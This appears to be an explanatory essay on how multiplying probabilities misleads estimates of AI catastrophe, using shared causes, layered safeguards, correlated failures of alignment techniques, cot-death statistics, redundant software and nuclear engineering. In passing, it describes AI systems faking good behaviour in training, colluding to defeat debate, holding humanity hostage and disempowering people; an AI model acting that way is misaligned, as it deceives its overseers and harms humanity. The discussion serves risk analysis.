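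Sales funnels are an easy case, however, because a business can count the people who reach each stage and see what fraction go on to the next. Each rate is therefore conditional on having reached that stage, so the later rates already reflect any tendency of keen customers to pass every stage. Nobody can measure the steps to an AI catastrophe this way, because that would require observing many civilisations that have built dangerous AI and counting how many regain control.

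### One common condition behind five steps

The first complaint would matter even if people chose sensible probabilities for each step and listed every route. Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, and each step, considered alone, has a 50 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5 to the power of 5, or about 3 percent.

Now suppose that a common condition connects them. In half of the possible worlds, people are careless about the danger and each step is 90 percent likely. In the other half they are careful and each step is 10 percent likely. Within each kind of world the steps are independent. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is

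½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

or about 30 percent, more than nine times the first answer. Practically all of it comes from the careless worlds.

| Step | Chance considered alone | Chance if all the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 29.5% |

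Most of the update comes from the first step. Once it has happened, the chance that people are careless rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the second step becomes likely. Multiplying the figures in the third column gives the right answer, while multiplying those in the second gives 3 percent. A forecaster who understands the problem but moves each later figure only halfway from the second column to the third, to about 66, 70, 70 and 70 percent, gets 11 percent. This is the partial updating that Kaufman conceded is hard to avoid.

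Christiano's conjunction of eight billion deaths has the same structure, with far more parts. An optimist defending 3 percent would have to argue that careless worlds are unlikely, or that carelessness has little effect on the later steps.

Some steps may instead make later ones less likely. AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments, which might then act in time to prevent the disempowerment that comes next in Carlsmith's list. In that case, multiplying separate estimates for the two premises would overstate the danger. This may be one reason to give disempowerment a low probability even after serious failures, though such failures would also be evidence that people can't control the systems.

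### Layers of safety

Optimists can also start from the safeguards against catastrophe. Safety engineers compare a series of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply this picture to AI over the next few thousand years. Their model has four layers, and humanity survives if any one holds. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues estimate each layer's chance of holding given that the earlier layers have failed, so multiplying the chances of failure follows the chain rule.

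| Chance that each layer holds if the earlier ones fail | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 25% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 65.6% |
| 5% | 81.5% |

Cappelen and colleagues make two mistakes with these numbers. They say that someone who gives every layer 5 to 25 percent should put the chance of destruction between roughly 24 and 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent, since 24 percent would be correct only if there were a fifth layer. They also say that the person in the first row thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the person who gives each layer 10 percent does. That is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99 and 34.4 percent, a ratio of about three.

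They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent, because each way of surviving faces serious obstacles and nobody should be 90 percent confident in all four. Listing ways to survive guards against one misuse of the method, in which sceptics doubt each item on a list of what must go wrong. Sceptics must instead explain why one of the ways to survive would work.

It doesn't remove the effect of middling probabilities, though. Even odds for each layer give 6.25 percent only because there are four layers. Cappelen and colleagues invite readers to add other survival stories, and one more layer with an even chance of holding would lower the result to 3.1 percent. This raises the conditioning problem again, because a fifth layer may not deserve even odds after the other four have failed.

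One layer's success can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, no one halts further development. In 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the technology, the loss of a city might have led to a ban. Someone who estimated the strength of each layer separately would miss this effect.

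Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether techniques for making AI systems safe are likely to fail together. They start with an example of ten techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that one technique fails only when all the others do, the chance is 10 percent and the last nine techniques add nothing. A single technique with a 1 percent chance of failing would then be ten times safer than all ten together.

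Even a small correlation makes the first figure badly wrong. Suppose each technique still has a 10 percent chance of failing overall, but there is a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats them all at once, and they otherwise fail independently. The chance that every technique fails is then 1.8 percent with two techniques, about 1.1 percent with three, and almost exactly 1 percent with ten, which is 100 million times the figure for ten independent techniques. Once there are three or four, adding another reduces the risk very little unless it can survive the shared condition.

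To look for such conditions, Dung and Mai check seven alignment techniques against seven general ways such techniques might fail. For example, AI systems might learn to fake good behaviour early in training, or might generalise dangerously from what they learn. Three of the techniques share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a system on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third uses a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three adjust a model in similar ways after its initial training, and all depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

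Other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a system that is only pretending to be safe. Representation engineering identifies and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. A system that pretends to be safe might defeat this technique, but unlike debate, it doesn't depend on systems not colluding. Dung and Mai's table shows only one weakness that both techniques share, dangerous generalisation, though Dung and Mai stress that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

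They infer that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. If one technique has a 10 percent chance of failing, adding a perfectly correlated copy leaves the risk that both fail at 10 percent, while adding an independent technique that fails 30 percent of the time reduces it to 3 percent.

Their comparison gives reasons to expect shared failures, but it doesn't show how strong the correlations are. Dung and Mai call the work exploratory, and some of the classifications are uncertain. They write that a technique called iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as free of both. Still, anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several techniques assumes that the correlations are negligible, which looks wrong for the three most similar techniques.

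### Listing many routes to disaster

People who expect a catastrophe can make the reverse mistake. Suppose someone lists twenty ways in which AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 5 percent chance, thinking that anything lower would sound overconfident. These chances add up to 100 percent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 64 percent. If they all depend on one condition, so that either every route leads to disaster or none does, the chance is 5 percent. Adding routes to the list raises the first two figures, just as adding required steps to an argument lowers the product of their probabilities.

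Kaufman gives an example of the inconsistency this can cause. A person who puts the chance of war at 50 percent might also give 50 percent each to war with Russia and war with China. These answers are consistent only if neither war would happen without the other. If the wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75 percent.

Harms lists several dangers outside Bentham's Bulldog's five stages. People could misuse an obedient AI system, a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon, or competition with AI could gradually push people aside. He is right that these belong in the total. But they share a cause, very capable AI, and anything that kept AI weak would remove them all. Adding separate estimates for each could count the same dangerous worlds several times.

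Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether some particular AI system will take over. He would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will ever deploy a system that takes over. Survival is then the conjunction, because it requires every developer to hold back. If each of a hundred developers has a 99 percent chance of holding back, and their choices are independent, the chance that they all do is about 37 percent. An effective treaty, or a safety method cheap enough for everybody to use, could raise that chance a great deal by restraining all of them at once.

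Carlsmith replied that such a state is important and that his report could perhaps have emphasised it more, but he thought that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many unrelated risks. Both ways of dividing the problem describe the same future, so someone who gets 5 percent from the list of premises and 63 percent from the list of developers has made a mistake in at least one of them. They should first check what the items on each list have in common.

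## What happened where independence could be checked

Nobody can rerun history to count how often dangers to humanity occur together. But in other fields, people have multiplied the probabilities of events, and others have later counted how often those events coincided. The best-known case comes from a murder trial.

### Two deaths in one family

In November 1999, an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996 at 11 weeks, and Harry in January 1998 at eight weeks. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden infant deaths that investigators cannot explain) in a family like the Clarks was 1 in 73 million. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the jury also heard that two such deaths would occur in the same family about once in a century.

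The figure is 1 in 8,543 multiplied by itself. Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008) explain the source of the 1 in 8,543 in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)*. A large British study counted how many of three risk factors each family had: a smoker in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 with more than one child. The rate of cot death was 1 in 8,543 for families with none of these, 1 in 214 for families with all three, and about 1 in 1,300 overall.

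In October 2001, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected publicly to the multiplication. Squaring the rate is valid only if cot deaths in the same family are independent, and nobody had produced evidence that they are. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever put the first at risk may well put the second at risk too. The society expected the error to be large and to make the deaths look more suspicious than they were. The study itself included the 1 in 73 million figure, but its chief author, Peter Fleming, later told a General Medical Council hearing that the figure "was never intended as a real statistical estimate" (The Independent, *Child abuse expert 'used statistics out of context' at cot death trial*).

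The judges quashed the convictions in 2003 mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. They added that the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. They also pointed out that a programme already existed to watch over babies born after a cot death in the family, which would be wasted effort if second deaths were as rare as the jury had heard.

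Researchers disagree about how much one cot death raises the chance of another. The Folbigg Inquiry's *Counsel assisting Part 2 Chapter 6* cites a 2004 estimate by Hill that the risk is five to ten times greater for a second sibling. Patient Care's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say* describes a later review, which found that earlier estimates of the increase ranged from 1.7 to 10.1 times and were mostly too high.

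Even a tenfold increase in the probability would only change it from 1 in 73 million to 1 in 7.3 million, which still seems like strong evidence of guilt. The Royal Statistical Society identified a second, equally important mistake, which was to treat the figure as the chance that Clark was innocent, as some newspapers had done. Two murders in one family are also very rare, and the jury had to compare the two explanations. If, say, two cot deaths happened in one family in 10 million and two murders in one in 100 million, a family with two dead babies would be ten times as likely to have suffered two cot deaths as two murders.

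Campbell and colleagues tested whether multiplying probabilities works once the shared causes are known. They assumed that cot deaths are independent among families with the same number of risk factors, and worked out how many second deaths to expect in an imaginary population of 100 million births.

| Risk factors | Share of births | Chance of one cot death | Expected second deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
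| None | 33.9% | 1 in 8,543 | 0.5 |
| One | 47.9% | 1 in 1,616 | 18 |
| Two | 16.5% | 1 in 596 | 47 |
| Three | 1.7% | 1 in 214 | 37 |

The total is about 102. Squaring the average rate for this population would give only about 48, because it ignores that deaths are concentrated in a few families. Families with all three risk factors have fewer than 2 percent of the births but more than a third of the second deaths.

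Campbell and colleagues then tested their method against data from 6,373 families that had already lost a baby, in which 18 second cot deaths had occurred. Their method predicted 14, with a range of 7 to 21. Using the average rate for all families would have given about 5, and using the rate from the trial would have given fewer than one. The test was loose because they did not know these families' risk factors and had to assume that such factors were common. Multiplying within groups still came much closer than treating all families as alike. The gap between 14 and 18 could be due to chance or to shared causes that nobody has measured.

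### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers sometimes guard against programming mistakes by having several people write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, any two versions should fail together on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the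 experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255.

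This is about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence. The excess is even greater for inputs on which three or more versions failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply less than one such input in the whole experiment, but there were 704, including two on which eight versions failed.

Attending the same university doesn't explain the students' joint failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian program failed on all of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

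Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs.

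They cautioned that they had tested only one fairly short program and that most of the students had little professional experience. Their result showed that using several versions may help less than the product of the failure rates suggests, not that it is useless. Interest in the method has recently revived. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program because language models have made them so cheap to write. But versions written by the same model aren't necessarily independent, since the model could make the same mistake in all of them.

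### Why people who work apart make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), published a year before Knight and Leveson's paper, explained that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly.

Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For a particular input, two programs written separately fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over all the inputs gives

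P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) show that the probability of two program versions both failing on a randomly chosen input equals the product that independence would predict plus the variance in difficulty between inputs. Because a variance is never negative, the product is too low unless every input is equally hard.

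Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each has a 40 percent chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60 percent chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but the chance of two tails is 26 percent (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²) instead of the 25 percent that independence would give.

The difference is small there because 40 and 60 percent are close together. It can be much larger when failures are rare. In a hypothetical case that Eckhardt and Lee consider realistic, almost 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and a few cause up to 10 percent of programs to fail. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 24 million, but the formula gives about six in a million, or 145 times as many. Under independence, five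 versions would be enough for a majority vote to go wrong less than once in a billion inputs, but in this case engineers would need 17.

Adding more versions of a program doesn't always make a majority vote more reliable. If most programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no number of versions can bring the failure rate below five in a million.

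The formula also applies to survival, with possible worlds in place of inputs and θ as the chance of surviving a year in each world. If the risk in each world is constant from year to year, the chance of surviving two years is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ between worlds. This is the two-year case of averaging over an unknown rate.

Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of the theory in which two teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages. Variation in difficulty between inputs can then make joint failures rarer than independence predicts. Suppose that half of all inputs test geometry and half test arithmetic. The first team's programs fail on 2 percent of the geometry inputs and none of the arithmetic inputs, and the second team's do the reverse. Each team's programs fail on 1 percent of inputs overall, so independence predicts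 a joint failure on one input in 10,000, but the two teams' programs never fail together because the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Popov and Littlewood think real methods are unlikely to differ this neatly, but even an imperfect difference can be better than using one method twice.

### How nuclear engineers allow for shared failures

A nuclear power station has spare pumps, valves and generators in case one fails. Engineers who assess its safety don't simply multiply the failure rates, because one flood, faulty part or maintenance mistake could disable both the original and the spare. They call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline for modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

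The simplest method attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to common causes and treats the rest as independent. It assumes that a common-cause event makes every component in the group fail (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*).

Suppose that a pump has a 1 percent chance of failing when somebody needs it, and that β is 5 percent. The common cause then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent, and each pump has a 0.95 percent chance of failing for reasons of its own. With two pumps, the chance that both fail is approximately

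0.0095² + 0.0005 = 0.00059

or about one in 1,700. Multiplying 1 percent by itself would give one in 10,000.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The second pump makes the station about 17 times safer, but the fourth adds almost nothing. An engineer who wants to reduce the risk further should separate the pumps, for instance by putting them in different rooms or buying them from different makers. The basic form of the method even leaves out the independent part of the sum, which matters a little with two pumps and hardly at all with more.

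The 5 percent is invented, but engineers can estimate such fractions from experience. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has a database for this purpose. Staff at a national laboratory search plant operators' reports for failures that shared a cause, record the details, and use them to estimate figures for risk models. In the NRC's experience, when a lapse at a plant is serious, a substantial part of the reason is often that it made common-cause failure more likely.

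The method is weak for large groups because the simplest model assumes that a common cause disables either all four pumps or none, when a real one might disable three. But it requires an engineer to state a number for dependence, which plain multiplication implicitly sets to zero.

### A trillion steps without a mistake

Computers look like the best evidence against multiplying yearly chances of survival. In his reply to AGB, Christiano asked how plausible it would once have seemed that somebody could build a machine that carries out trillions of operations without an error that spoils the result. One mistake can spread through all the later steps. Every machine anyone had seen made mistakes fairly often, and bigger machines made more, because each extra part could fail, including the parts meant to correct errors. He thought it would still have been unwise to call such a computer very improbable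 without examining the engineering, because there were many possible designs and people were going to search for one that worked.

If each step has a one in a million chance of going wrong, the chance that a trillion steps all go right has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point. The chance of surviving a billion years at the Stern Review's rate is equally small, because a million failures are expected in each case.

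The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Instead of sending a signal down one wire, the machine sends it down a whole bundle. At regular intervals, components compare the wires three at a time and pass on the majority's signal. These components also make mistakes. If a share x of the wires is wrong, and each component errs with probability ε, the share that is wrong after a vote is

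ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If each component has an error rate ε of 1 percent, the share of wrong wires in a bundle falls from 10 percent to 3.7 percent after one vote, 1.4 percent after two and 1.1 percent after three. Mistakes no longer accumulate, so the machine can keep running. The method works only if each component errs less than one time in six, because above that rate the votes introduce errors faster than they remove them.

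In a simpler version, suppose the machine carries out every step several times and takes a majority vote before moving on, and the voting itself never fails. Each run of a step still has a one in a million chance of error.

| Copies of each step | Expected errors in a trillion steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point |
| 3 | 3 | 5% |
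| 5 | 0.00001 | 99.999% |

Five unreliable copies turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. But this calculation multiplies the copies' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are nearly independent. If one error in a thousand comes from something that affects all the copies at once, such as a power surge, the vote cannot catch those errors, and about a thousand of them will occur in a trillion steps. The chance of a perfect run with five copies then has 434 zeros after the decimal point. For an even chance of success, shared errors would have to occur less than about seven times in ten trillion steps.

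Christiano anticipated the complaint that he had picked computers knowing they had turned out well. He asked for cases in which the pessimist's rule of thumb had worked, which would make reliable computers look like the exception. Nuclear pumps and student programs are a partial answer. In both, adding spares improved safety much less than multiplying the individual failure probabilities would predict, because the spares shared weaknesses. But this is evidence about backups, and it doesn't establish that long sequences of steps usually fail.

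### Language models and a constant error rate

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has used a product of many chances as an argument against language models. These models write a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the range of correct ones, he argues, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

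P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

This is the same formula as for surviving n years at a constant risk. If e is 0.1 percent, a 10,000-token answer has a 0.005 percent chance of being right.

The formula assumes that the error probability e is the same for every token, whatever came before, and that mistakes cannot be corrected. Critics have challenged both assumptions. Many tokens are easy to predict, like the last word of a familiar phrase, so the risk of error may be concentrated in the few places where several continuations are plausible. A model may also detect and correct an earlier mistake, whereas extinction is irreversible.

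Concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. Suppose only one token in a hundred is risky, and the chance of error there is 10 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent per token, and the chance that an answer of 10,000 tokens is right falls to 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. The critics' argument works only if the number of risky choices grows more slowly than the length of the answer. Correction helps more directly. If the model catches 99 percent of its errors, the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens rises to 90 percent. That chance still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer, but a hundred times more slowly. LeCun's formula is therefore of little use for estimating how long a correct answer can be until somebody measures the rate of uncorrected errors.

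Measurements exist for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. METR, an organisation that tests them, records how long skilled people take over each task and how often an agent succeeds at it. In 2025, Toby Ord used these data to ask whether agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. If so, their success rate has a half-life, as manganese-56 does. For an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of length T,

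S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, so an agent with a constant failure rate should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, did not closely fit a constant failure rate. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50 percent chance of success at a task length of 4 hours and 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put the length for 80 percent success at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The model failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate fitted to the longer ones would suggest.

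Differences in difficulty can produce this even if the failure rate never changes within a task. Suppose that 30 percent of tasks are of a kind on which the agent has a half-life of 20 minutes, and that on the other 70 percent its half-life is 10 hours. Its overall success rate on tasks of 27 minutes is then

0.3 × 2^(−27/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−27/600) = 0.80

The mixture gives a 50 percent success rate on tasks of 289 minutes, and it reproduces both of METR's figures. Its average failure rate drops as tasks get longer, as it did in Proschan's records of aeroplane repairs. A falling failure rate within each task could produce the same two figures, so these figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

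The 27 minutes also depends on a choice of curve. METR does not find a large group of 27-minute tasks and count the successes. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length, and reads off both lengths from that. In terms of task length, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where b controls how steeply success falls. With b equal to 1, this is the same curve as AGB's halving rule, and it would put the 80 percent length at a quarter of the 50 percent length, or 72 minutes. METR's two figures imply that b is about 0.58, so success falls even more gradually with length.

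The choice of curve probably explains only a little of the gap. A logistic curve with the same height and slope as an exponential one at the 50 percent point would put the 80 percent length at 37 percent of the 50 percent length, close to Ord's 32 percent. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 is 9 percent. A single constant failure rate therefore describes this agent poorly across all the tasks, though it could still describe each kind of task well.

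### From repeated trials to a single history

We can't infer from cot deaths and computer programs how often independence fails in general. Knight and Leveson tested independence because they already suspected that programmers make the same mistakes. Physicists who checked the decay of manganese-56 found that independence held very well.

The size of the errors doesn't carry over to extinction either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two programs failed on ten times as many inputs as expected under independence, and at least three failed on about 1,500 times as many. Small dependencies between the parts of a conjunction matter more as it gets longer, and survival for a billion years has far more parts than any of these examples.

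Nuclear engineers can estimate the effect of shared causes from the records of many plants. No such records exist for human extinction, so an estimate has to come from arguments about how particular dangers and protections work. Spare pumps and separately written programs are layers of safety, so the engineering cases are more relevant to the optimist who multiplies the failure rates of several layers of safety than to the pessimist who multiplies yearly chances of survival.

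Computers are a better example for the optimist, because people made a long chain of steps reliable by finding and correcting errors along the way. But computer designers could test each part, replace the bad ones and start again after a crash. Humanity can learn from smaller disasters, and people in one place can help those in another recover, but nobody would be left to correct an error that killed everyone.
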